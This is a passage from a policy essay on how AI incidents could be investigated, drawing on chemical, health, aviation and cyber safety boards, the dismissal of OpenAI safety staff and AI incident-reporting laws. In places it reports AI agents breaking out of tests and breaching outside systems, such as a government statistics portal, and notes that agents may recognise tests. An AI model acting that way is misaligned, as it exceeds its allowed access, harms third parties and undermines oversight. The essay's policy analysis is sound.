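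*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". On a natural reading, that covers the consequences of reporting but not the harm being reported. For voluntary schemes, the paper also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay at the start and get back in stages for taking part in good faith. This would reward candour without taking anything from victims.

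LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, calls liability safe harbours a risky strategy because nobody knows how large the risks from AI are or how well the precautions work. It adds that companies sued for negligence can already cite their good practices in their defence. That objection applies mainly to immunity in return for approved precautions, and less to a rule that only keeps an early report out of court.

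Another option is to pay victims without asking who was at fault. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity in exchange for audits and disclosure, and with no-fault compensation. A no-fault fund could quickly pay a dentist whose server an AI agent had damaged. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one, so contributions would have to rise with a company's record of harm.

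American aviation has long offered a limited protection of this kind. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA can avoid a fine or suspension by the FAA, unless the violation was a crime or caused an accident. A trial scheme for AI could likewise begin with near misses, because they leave no victim who could go uncompensated. It would be worth continuing if companies began to report events that outsiders would otherwise never have discovered, but it would have achieved very little if they reported only what a journalist was about to publish.

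### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

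Korbak said OpenAI gave the reason only orally, and that it was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reported being told that the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Balesni also reported a hint that intellectual property had been leaked, and denied sharing any. Wang was told that the problem was access to an executive's email. Wang said OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting and that the IT department had failed to remove it when asked.

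Korbak, Wang and Balesni also wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They say the company was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They also say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

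OpenAI disputes this account. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, and METR declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers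 and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

A safe space like HSSIB's would have covered only part of this. METR was there by invitation, so the protection would have applied only if a public board had run the inquiry or the law had extended it to approved outside investigators. With that protection, Korbak could have handed over confidential material that the investigation needed without breaching a duty of confidence to OpenAI, because the English Act overrides such duties. The law would also have barred the investigators from telling OpenAI what Korbak said. But OpenAI might still have found out from messages on its own systems, and then the secrecy would have done little to protect Korbak.

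Korbak would also have needed a ban on retaliation. Ordinary whistleblower law may not provide one because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, it protects people who report violations of the law, and many AI risks are still legal. Some newer state AI laws go further. The simplest rule for an AI board would be to protect any employee who gives its investigators relevant information in good faith, even if no one has broken a law.

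Even that rule would not have covered Wang's access to the email account, or Balesni's work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. It also should not stop a company from dismissing someone who actually leaked its secrets to a competitor. The difficult case is an employee who has spoken to investigators and is also accused of something else. Under some American whistleblower laws, once the employee shows that protected conduct contributed to the dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to show its evidence about Korbak to a court or an official, though not necessarily to the public.

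## What keeps an investigating body independent?

A law can keep a witness's words secret, but the witness still has to trust the investigators, and that trust depends on who can pressure the investigators. At OpenAI in August 2026, the company could pressure them because it controlled access to the evidence and could redact the report. A public board with its own legal powers is much better protected from companies, but less protected from politicians, who appoint its leaders and fund it. Between January 2025 and October 2026, governments removed every member of one American review board and tried to abolish both the CSB and HSSIB.

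### Five powers

HSSIB describes itself in *Our Board* as an "independent arms-length body" of the health department, but that description gives an outsider little to check. It is easier to find out who appoints and removes the body's leaders, sets its budget, decides what it investigates, employs its experts, and controls publication.

It also matters whom the body is independent of. An investigator paid by an AI company may go easy on it. One employed by a regulator will struggle to report that the regulator contributed to an accident. And if a minister can replace the chair at will, the body may avoid subjects that would embarrass the government, even if it has no ties to industry or the regulator.

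Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation and limited presidents' control over the board. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party (Beyer, Birnbaum and Zech, *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity?*, 2018). The CSB's statute has no party limit.

Sometimes the government is itself involved in the events a board investigates. Beyer and colleagues, who were considering an NTSB for computer security, pointed out that the US government carries out surveillance and develops cyberweapons, so a federal board might not be objective about some attacks. They recommended keeping the board as far as possible from the military and intelligence agencies. A 2016 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank, however, had suggested placing such a unit in the Department of Homeland Security or an office under the Director of National Intelligence. An AI board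 would face the same difficulty when investigating any model that the armed forces or intelligence agencies use.

### The CSB and the White House

The first Trump administration proposed ending the CSB's funding, but Congress kept funding it. The second Trump administration tried again in May 2025. Its 2026 budget proposal set aside about $844,000 to close the agency by September 2026, arguing that the board duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025).

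All three agencies may respond to the same explosion, but they produce different things. After a fatal fire in 2022 at an Ohio refinery that BP had part-owned, OSHA proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP for breaking safety procedures. The CSB recommended that refineries have policies for managing chemical overflows, advice that is useful to companies that had nothing to do with the fire.

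The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the chemical safety board, which the United Steelworkers also wanted to keep. The council's members include ExxonMobil, which had fought the board's subpoenas in court. Companies may support the board partly because it cannot fine them, but a company can also dislike being investigated and still want to read about its competitors' accidents. AI developers might come to feel the same way, though there are far fewer of them and they compete more directly.

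Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board $14 million for 2026, $400,000 less than the year before, in a bill the president signed on 23 January (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). The White House then again proposed no funding, this time for 2027. The board therefore has to defend its funding every year, and staff with other job offers may leave before the outcome is known.

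A president can also weaken the board by leaving its seats empty. The members approve its reports and budget, but it has not had all five since 2011. The first Trump administration appointed only one new member, Katherine Lemos, and the backlog grew. For more than a year from May 2020, Lemos was the only member, so she alone could approve reports. She resigned in 2022. By June 2025 the board had three members, all Biden nominees, and by the end of that September it had two. If a president nominates nobody, the remaining terms eventually run out and no one is left to approve reports, even if Congress funds the board every year.

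Some of the CSB's problems were internal. Rafael Moure-Eraso resigned as chair in March 2015 after members of Congress from both parties complained about the agency's management. Its later leaders cleared the backlog with little extra money. Independence protects bad managers as well as good ones, so somebody has to be able to audit the board without directing it. The 2026 funding law requires the EPA's inspector general, who audits the CSB, to use EPA staff for the job and not to appoint anyone to a position at the board.

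### The plan to merge HSSIB with the regulator

In England, the threat to HSSIB was a merger. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review of patient safety recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC, and the government included the move in its 2026 Health Bill.

Dash had examined six organisations and found the system cluttered. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill told MPs that patients had more than 70 routes for raising concerns or giving feedback, and that about 40 public bodies had a formal role in quality and safety (debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*, 2026). Investigations and inquiries kept producing recommendations that nobody was clearly responsible for carrying out. The Department of Health and Social Care argued that hospitals would pay more attention to HSSIB's recommendations if they came from the regulator, the CQC, and hoped that the CQC's inspectors would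 learn from HSSIB's investigators.

The point about attention is reasonable, because HSSIB can only recommend. But Bernard Jenkin, the Conservative MP whose select committee first proposed the body, replied that HSSIB had added few recommendations. Some 30 public inquiries had made about 1,400, while HSSIB had made 56 in its first 34 months. Jenkin also called it cheap, at £6.3 million a year. By his figures, eight HSSIB investigations into suicides in mental health care cost £850,000 in total, while a public inquiry into a single mental health trust in Essex will probably cost more than £5 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to public inquiries, which also have to give families an account of particular deaths.

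The government offered several safeguards. The investigators would have formed a separate unit, and the law would still have barred them from passing protected material to the CQC's inspectors except in defined cases. Ministers promised not to start the transfer until the CQC, which had well-known problems, had improved. However, the Department of Health and Social Care planned to leave the unit's governance out of the legislation, so a later minister could presumably have changed it without asking Parliament. The bill also let the CQC appoint the person who would decide whether to release protected material outside the unit. Gill said this would probably be the CQC's chief executive, in which case the head of the inspectors would have decided when they could see what witnesses had said in confidence.

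If a patient died on a ward that the CQC had recently inspected and found safe, an investigator would want to know what the inspectors had missed. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) quotes Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, telling MPs that a directorate of the CQC would find it "very difficult" to comment on how the CQC managed safety. Benneyworth and Ted Baker, who chairs HSSIB's board, are both former CQC chief inspectors. People who once worked for a regulator can still criticise it, but they are in a much weaker position to do so while it employs them.

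HSSIB's predecessor had been in a similar position. It was part of NHS Improvement for a time, according to HSSIB's *HSIB legacy*, and it addressed one of the recommendations in its hip report to NHS Improvement. The connection did no obvious harm in that case, but the recommendation did not accuse NHS Improvement of causing the error.

The CQC did not want the arrangement either. In May 2026 it warned the Health and Social Care Committee of a conflict of interest, according to Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'*. After the merger, its investigators might know of a danger that its inspectors had not heard about and could not act on. Its board would have to answer for a unit whose work it could not fully see. The two sides might also face each other in court, for instance if the inspectors applied for the investigators' records. The CQC had found no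 practical way to remove the conflict completely. Its objection is more persuasive than HSSIB's own because the CQC stood to gain staff and powers from the merger.

The merger could also have increased ministers' influence. The health secretary can already order HSSIB to investigate a subject, but has rarely done so. Caroline Johnson, a Conservative health spokesperson, told MPs that the government's impact assessment expected the health secretary to direct "the vast majority" of investigations in future. One proposed amendment would have put the unit under a committee with most members from outside the CQC. This would have given the investigators some independence from the CQC, but less from the health secretary, who would have appointed the committee's chair.

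HSSIB was badly placed to defend itself. When the government announced the legislation in May, HSSIB (2026) said it was working with the department on the transition and wanted its investigators kept separate from regulation. Outsiders could be more blunt, and those who raised concerns included patient safety managers, the academic Carl Macrae and a cross-party group of MPs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). Ministers dropped the plan to transfer HSSIB's functions in October, while the bill was in the House of Lords. The Department of Health and Social Care still described the legislation as a bill in mid-November, but HSSIB can continue whether or not it passes because its powers come from the 2022 Act.

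Even a threat of abolition can damage an investigating body. The government expected that HSSIB might lose some staff during the transition and might start fewer investigations or pause new ones. There is no clear sign that this happened early on. HSSIB launched 16 investigations in 2025–26, although the Dash review had appeared in July 2025.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had much less legal protection than either body. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to review serious computer security incidents. Its members all had other jobs, either as senior officials at agencies such as the FBI or as security experts in the private sector. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

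The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, was about Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also repeatedly questioned Microsoft about a blog post on how the hackers might have obtained the key, until the company corrected the post. A board without subpoena power can evidently be tough on one of the government's main suppliers. But Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to cooperate with such a large customer, and a smaller company with no federal contracts might have refused.

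The board's deputy chair was Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft for government business. Dmitri Alperovitch served as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that also competes with Microsoft, but left in 2020. Anyone who understands such an attack well enough to investigate it has probably worked for an organization with an interest in the result.

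The government also had considerable control over the board's work. The executive order told the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies. Instead, the board's first report covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and it never published a review of SolarWinds. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this was a sensible choice of priorities or a way to avoid embarrassing the government. A duty like HSSIB's, to explain publicly why a case has been abandoned, would have helped.

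In January 2025, as the new administration took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The department said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was reviewing a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies at the time. Congress had not created the board, so the department did not need congressional consent to dismiss its members. Over the following year, the same administration tried to close the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and failed, largely because Congress had to pass the budget.

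| | CSB | HSSIB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints the leaders** | The president, with the Senate's consent | The health secretary appoints the chair | The Department of Homeland Security |
| **Who sets the budget** | Congress, after a White House proposal | The health department | The Department of Homeland Security |
| **Who decides what to investigate** | The chair, within duties set by statute; members can vote to recall a team | HSSIB, though the health secretary can order an investigation | The president or the homeland security secretary could order a review |
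| **Who employs the experts** | The board | HSSIB, with outside advisers | Mostly the members' own agencies and companies |
| **Who controls publication** | The board members, by vote | HSSIB | The Department of Homeland Security |

A bill introduced in November 2026 proposes a new review board for both cyber and AI incidents.

### Who could investigate an AI company?

An AI board would also have trouble finding experts without ties, probably more than the other boards do, because few people outside the frontier developers have trained a very large model. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. Such a background doesn't make anyone biased, but readers of a report will want to know about it.

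Owning shares is a more obvious problem. An investigator who still owned a stake in OpenAI as large as Daniel Kokotajlo's could lose a lot of money by writing a harsh report about the company, while one with shares in a competitor might gain. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter that affects their own financial interests. The rule also applies if they are negotiating for a job with a company the matter affects, but it does not cover someone who only hopes for one.

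Evaluators have a different conflict of interest, because they may have tested the model they later investigate. METR assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a few months before the public learned of their test intrusions. A thorough investigator might ask whether the assessment should have caught the weak isolation of the test networks. METR would be a poor choice to answer that question, just as the CQC would be a poor judge of its own inspections. METR also depends on the developers' cooperation for its ordinary work, even if it refuses payment from them.

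Putting investigators inside a government testing institute does not necessarily make them more independent. The AI Security Institute had near misses of its own in July 2026. If the UK had put its AI investigators there, they would have had to investigate their employer.

Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would leave a board with very little expertise. Separating the tasks makes more sense. METR's staff could explain how they had tested a model and help to read its transcripts, while people who had no part in that assessment judged whether it was good enough. A board can also do some of its work without frontier AI specialists. A former chemical or aviation investigator who has never trained a model can ask a manager why a test network was connected to the internet, and might do it better than a specialist would.

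### Waiting periods, borrowed staff and levies

Cooling-off rules keep people off cases involving a recent employer. For a year after leaving an employer, US federal employees generally can't work on matters in which it is a party, unless their agency allows an exception. In AI, much of an engineer's technical knowledge can go out of date in that time. A former OpenAI engineer could still work on a Google case during that year. But at least four developers had test intrusions involving the contractor Irregular, and the rule would exclude recent employees of all of them from a joint investigation, though the board could still interview them as witnesses.

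Investigators who leave could also face a waiting period before joining an AI company, so that nobody softens a report in the hope of a job offer. This would make recruitment harder, because AI companies pay far more than governments do. The board might have to pay its former staff during the waiting period.

Secondments give a board current expertise without a permanent hire. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable by two more. It cannot borrow them from private companies, which keeps developers' employees out of the agency's own staff but also excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models.

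Through its party system, the NTSB can use a company's engineers without hiring them, and it can punish a party that misuses its position. In June 2024, the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation of a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, after a Boeing executive told journalists unpublished details about the investigation.

Industry could also pay for the investigations. Beyer and colleagues describe a 2018 proposal by the legal scholars Scott Shackelford and Austin Brady to fund a computer safety board's investigations partly in this way. Charging each company for its own investigation would give it a reason to keep the inquiry short. A compulsory levy on every large developer avoids that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees from the companies it regulates. But Congress still decides how much the commission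 may spend, so a levy mainly saves taxpayers money and gives little protection from politicians. A levy would not have answered the White House's argument that the CSB duplicated other agencies.

Fixed funding gives an investigating body more independence but does not guarantee it. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw up to a capped amount from the Federal Reserve each year without a congressional vote. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the president had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap by almost half. An AI board with guaranteed funding could be weakened in the same way if its leaders did not want to spend the money.

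Longer, staggered terms would make it harder to install such leaders. On a five-member board with staggered five-year terms, one seat opens each year, so a president fills four seats in one four-year term. With ten-year terms, one seat opens every two years, and the president fills two. Letting members stay until a successor takes over, as NTSB members may, helps prevent vacancies. None of this helps much if a president can dismiss members early. The law lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing an NTSB member, but in May 2025 President Trump removed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term had ended.

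## Do recommendations without legal force change anything?

A board can be independent of governments and companies and still write reports that nobody acts on. A company that adopts a recommendation has to pay for the change now, while the accident it might prevent may never happen, and there is no fine for refusing. Careless companies are probably the most likely to refuse, and careful ones may agree only because they had already planned the change. Companies could therefore adopt most of a board's recommendations and still prevent very few accidents by doing so.

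Supporters of safety boards usually reply that giving investigators enforcement powers would make things worse. Baker (2026), HSSIB's chair, argues in *Building a safer future for patients* that people disclose less to an inquiry meant to establish individual responsibility. An enforcer would also have its own past decisions to defend, such as OSHA's decision to withdraw a citation at Texas City. Some of the people who could prevent an accident are outside a safety regulator's authority, but the CSB can address recommendations to trade associations, unions and legislatures as well as to companies.

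These are good reasons to keep investigators out of enforcement, but they don't establish that anyone follows the recommendations.

### The CSB's record

By July 2026 the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) had issued 1,047 recommendations and closed 927 of them, or 89%, according to the running count on its *News Release Sign Up* page. The CSB describes its closed recommendations as "successfully closed", but a closed recommendation has not necessarily been adopted. The board also closes a recommendation when the recipient has refused or never replied and the board sees no point in arguing further, when the plant no longer exists, or when the recipient has persuaded the board that the recommendation was mistaken.

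The CSB's *Recommendations Statistics* page separated these outcomes in January 2017, when the total stood at 788:

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed:** recipient did what the board asked, an acceptable alternative, or more | 523 | 66% |
| **Closed:** recipient refused, did too little or never replied | 23 | 3% |
| **Closed:** no longer applicable, or the board reconsidered | 53 | 7% |
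| **Open:** recipient has an acceptable plan | 52 | 7% |
| **Open:** awaiting a reply or the board's evaluation | 120 | 15% |
| **Open:** unacceptable reply, or none | 17 | 2% |

Recipients had adopted two-thirds of the recommendations, and the board had recorded refusal, inadequate action or no response for about 5%. That is a better record than the objection implies. But the figures are old, the board was judging the responses to its own advice, and a reminder to staff counts the same as a redesigned valve.

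Recipients can abandon a change after the board closes a recommendation. The board has therefore surveyed major closed recommendations three times to check whether recipients were still following them, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* page. But even a lasting change may not have prevented an accident. For example, a refinery that installs a better alarm might never have overfilled another tower even without it.

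The board publishes the number of days each investigation took, but its performance measures for recommendations cover only how many it closed or advanced. Some recommendations take years to close. In March 2026 the board closed one to California's governor and legislature, more than 13 years after the refinery fire that prompted it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). In May it closed one to the American Petroleum Institute that came from a 2019 tank fire, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026). The board counted both as adopted. These delays include the time it took to investigate.

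### One industry standard and one missing rule

The American Petroleum Institute acted on the CSB's requests after Texas City. In 2010, three years after the board's final report, it published standards on measuring the risk of major accidents and on limiting worker fatigue. The standards are voluntary, but any refinery can use them, including those that have never had a serious accident.

The board had much less success with OSHA. In November 2006 it recommended a standard on combustible dust, which can explode when it hangs in the air. Fifteen months later, sugar dust exploded at the Imperial Sugar refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA started work on a rule in 2009 but never finished it. The CSB classed OSHA's response as unacceptable in 2013, and OSHA took the rule off its agenda in 2017. OSHA usually needs years to write a rule, so a prompt start would probably not have helped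 the workers at Imperial Sugar, but it could have helped workers in later explosions.

The legal duty to answer the CSB within 180 days produced letters but no rule.

Even small recommendations can stay open for years. In May 2008, after an explosion at a chemical plant in Massachusetts, the CSB asked the International Code Council, which writes model building and fire codes, to revise its fire code. One requested change was to add the words "printing inks" to a definition. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page still listed the recommendation as open in early 2026.

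### Hospitals with too many recommendations

In England, anyone who receives a recommendation from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) must reply in writing by a deadline HSSIB sets. Under section 116 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, the reply must set out what the recipient proposes to do, and HSSIB may publish it. The section does not require the recipient to carry out the proposal.

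The duty to reply seems to work. Baker reports that all 56 recommendations HSSIB has made since April 2024 received a formal response. By August 2026, however, 45 were still open. Baker says action was under way on 30 of these, which leaves the state of the others unclear. Some recommendations were only months old, so the low completion rate doesn't mean that recipients ignored them.

Recipients of a recommendation face little further pressure once they have replied. For *What systemic factors impact implementation of HSSIB recommendations?* (2025), Durrant, an HSSIB investigator who did the work as a student project, reviewed 283 recommendations and interviewed representatives of five national bodies. The only systematic oversight Durrant found was a request for an update at 90 days. The most common obstacle was money, because national bodies receive funds for particular work and cannot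 easily move them to a recommendation that arrives mid-year without a cost estimate.

Hospitals receive so much advice, and feel so unable to refuse it, that they cannot act on it all. This is almost the opposite of the problem that critics of safety boards expect. The Dash review, published as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), counted more than 450 recommendations on maternity care alone in five years. The great majority of recommendations to the NHS included no estimate of their cost or likely effect. Some clinical staff had moved into supervisory jobs to check whether their colleagues were following the recommendations.

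HSSIB had reached a similar conclusion the year before in *Recommendations but no action*. Hospitals and other providers described being "swamped" by recommendations, some of which contradicted each other. They hesitated to reject even irrelevant ones, because turning down something labelled "patient safety" can make a hospital look defensive.

Penny Dash, chair of NHS England, proposed that the National Quality Board, which brings together the main NHS organisations, keep a register of recommendations and decide which deserve priority. The register is a good idea, but letting the board set priorities is riskier. In the July 2026 debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a critic of the plan objected that the board would be under political direction, and pointed out that Britain's aviation regulator cannot stop the air accident investigator from making a recommendation. In *Supplementary written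 evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash, Chair, NHS England (HB109)*, Dash (2026) told MPs that hospital leaders had complained of an "inordinate number of reports and recommendations". They may well be right, but Dash is not a neutral judge of how many is too many, because NHS England is one of the bodies that must respond to HSSIB's recommendations.

### Has anyone measured the effect on accidents?

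These boards' published figures don't isolate the effect of investigations on later accidents. In 2008, the NTSB did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations, according to the Safety Board's *Status definitions*. Britain's railways have become safer by virtually every significant measure since the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) opened in 2005, according to RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). But trains, track and signalling have changed too, and no one can observe how safe the railways would have become without RAIB.

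The effect of a recommendation is also hard to detect. Suppose a type of chemical accident happens four times a year, and a recommendation cuts that to three. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 55 years of records before the change and another 55 after it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Also, when a recommendation changes a national code, the change applies to every plant at once, so there are no unaffected plants for comparison.

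HSSIB's best-known success shows why it is hard to measure the effect of recommendations. Its predecessor investigated the death of a man with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, and contributed to new national guidance on diagnosis. Emergency aortic surgery rose by 82% over ten years, or more than 300 extra patients a year. HSSIB's chief executive told MPs this meant 300 lives saved, but the figure counts operations, and not every patient survives one. The ten years must also have begun before the predecessor opened in 2017. Baker also credits doctors and patient campaigners, and accepts that attribution is difficult.

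A smaller but more convincing example is HSSIB's investigation into jaundice in newborn babies, which led to a change in national guidance. HSSIB later checked how its recommendation had affected patients, which few investigating bodies do. At one trust, a new automatic laboratory process had flagged abnormal results in 72 babies before any clinician had asked for a jaundice test, though staff might have caught some of these cases later anyway.

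There is better evidence on a related question, whether bad publicity changes companies' behaviour. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a set amount. The economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount, and found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. This result is encouraging for boards that publish refusals. But OSHA was announcing fines, and readers might care less about an unfavourable grade from a board that cannot impose fines.

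### Pressure without enforcement

The simplest way to get a change made is to ask for it before the report comes out. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) discusses problems with companies during an investigation and makes a formal recommendation only if the problem remains. According to its *Annual Safety Review 2025*, the AAIB made nine recommendations in 2025, and the industry took 97 significant safety actions as a direct result of its investigations. The count is the AAIB's own, and companies would presumably have taken some of those actions anyway, but most of the branch's influence still came from outside its formal recommendations.

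In the 1980s and 1990s the branch issued hundreds of recommendations, many with direct instructions. It now describes the risk and the result it wants, and usually lets the recipient choose the solution.

When the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) makes a recommendation, the recipient has 90 days to say what it will do and when, or to explain why it will do nothing. The branch then has 60 days to grade the reply as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate, and it publishes both the reply and the grade. These rules, set out in the AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018), are stricter than those of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) because they require reasons for a refusal and a published grade. For recommendations made since 2019, the branch also tracks whether the recipient has finished the promised work, but it does not judge whether the work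 was effective.

Requiring a reply by a deadline doesn't guarantee a thoughtful one. HSSIB's 2024 report describes a family whose 22-month-old son had died. The coroner wrote to six national bodies, and all six replied as the law required. The family found the replies "generic", felt that each body was passing responsibility to another, and learned that they had no way to challenge the replies.

On the railways, a regulator gives recommendations some force. RAIB normally sends its recommendations to the safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which must consider each one, make sure the right company does too, and report back. The ORR publishes its responses by year on its *Health and safety enforcement* page. RAIB describes the arrangement as three independent parties (investigator, regulator and industry) with "a little bit of inbuilt conflict". RAIB's investigators never have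 to threaten a company, because one that ignores them will have to explain itself to a regulator that can. The arrangement is weakest when a recommendation criticises the regulator itself.

Buyers can act on a recommendation even when regulators do not. In October 2023, HSSIB found that the national contract for family doctors did not specifically require continuity of care, and it recommended that the health department look at adding it. The contract now includes the requirement. An insurer could similarly charge more to a company that had rejected a recommendation. To set the price, it would need to estimate how much the recommended change would reduce claims. There have been too few serious AI incidents to make that estimate.

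### Recommendations to AI developers

An AI board would send most of its recommendations to a handful of companies. Follow-up would be much easier than in the NHS, because one public page could show every developer's answer to the same request. Each refusal would also be more serious, because one frontier developer's models may serve hundreds of millions of people. In the chemical industry, most plants may still adopt a safeguard that one company among thousands rejects.

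The British aviation timetable allows 150 days for a reply and its grading, and the CSB waits 270 days before it records a failure to respond. By then, the developer may have replaced the model involved. An AI board could demand an answer within two weeks if the same fault still threatened outsiders, and allow 90 days for changes to management. It should also avoid recommendations about a single model, such as retraining Claude Mythos 5, because they would soon be useless. A recommendation to prove before each test that an agent cannot reach live services would also apply to later models.

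Developers also replace models often, which makes it harder to know when to close a recommendation. A developer might train one model to stop when a task is impossible, only for the next model to lack that behaviour. The board should therefore check at each major release that important recommendations are still being followed, rather than only from time to time, as the CSB does.

An AI incident board could learn far more about whether its recommendations had worked by checking for itself than by reading a letter from the company. After the visa applications, for example, a board could have given Anthropic's next model the same task with a broken practice form and counted how often it looked for the real one. Since an agent may recognise a test, the board would also need records from ordinary use. A law that gave the board access only until it published its report would prevent both checks.

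If a developer refused to follow a published recommendation, the board could pass it to a regulator, or to a government with the power to order security improvements, without handing over any interviews. Public agencies and large companies could also ask about unanswered recommendations before buying a model. But as the consequences of refusing grow, companies will fight the findings harder, and a badly judged recommendation will cost everyone who follows it more. An AI board that wanted this influence would have to estimate the cost of following its recommendations, which HSSIB does not do.

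An AI incident board would also have to avoid overwhelming developers with advice, as English health bodies have done to hospitals. Testing institutes, outside evaluators, several American states and the victims of an incident may all tell the same company to isolate its test networks, in slightly different words. A shared public register would let the board support an existing recommendation instead of writing another, provided that nobody could remove inconvenient recommendations.

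## What does the law require after an AI incident, and what new bodies are proposed?

A safety board can only investigate the incidents it hears about. AI companies have to report some incidents in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will require reports from the start of 2027. None of these laws requires an independent investigation. Most of the intrusions that AI companies disclosed in 2026 also seem to fall outside the legal definitions of an incident.

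### What developers must report

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does an outside investigation follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Not required |
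| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from January 2027) | The same | 72 hours | A state agency | Not required |
| **EU AI Act** | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required, though the AI Office can investigate as a regulator |
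| **White House process** | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a system still in design | Not required |

The state laws apply to frontier developers. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

The EU definition of a serious incident covers events that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to DLA Piper (2025), it also covers serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the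 Act, gives them two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A company that fails to report can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

Short reporting deadlines help less than they seem to, because they usually run from when the company discovers the incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by the Australian government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and wrote to a general government inbox on 10 September (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). A 72-hour rule would have removed most of the delay between discovery and notification, but not the delay before discovery, which depended on how well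 OpenAI monitored its agents.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of LawAI help explain why. They compare the breach with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in all three state laws.

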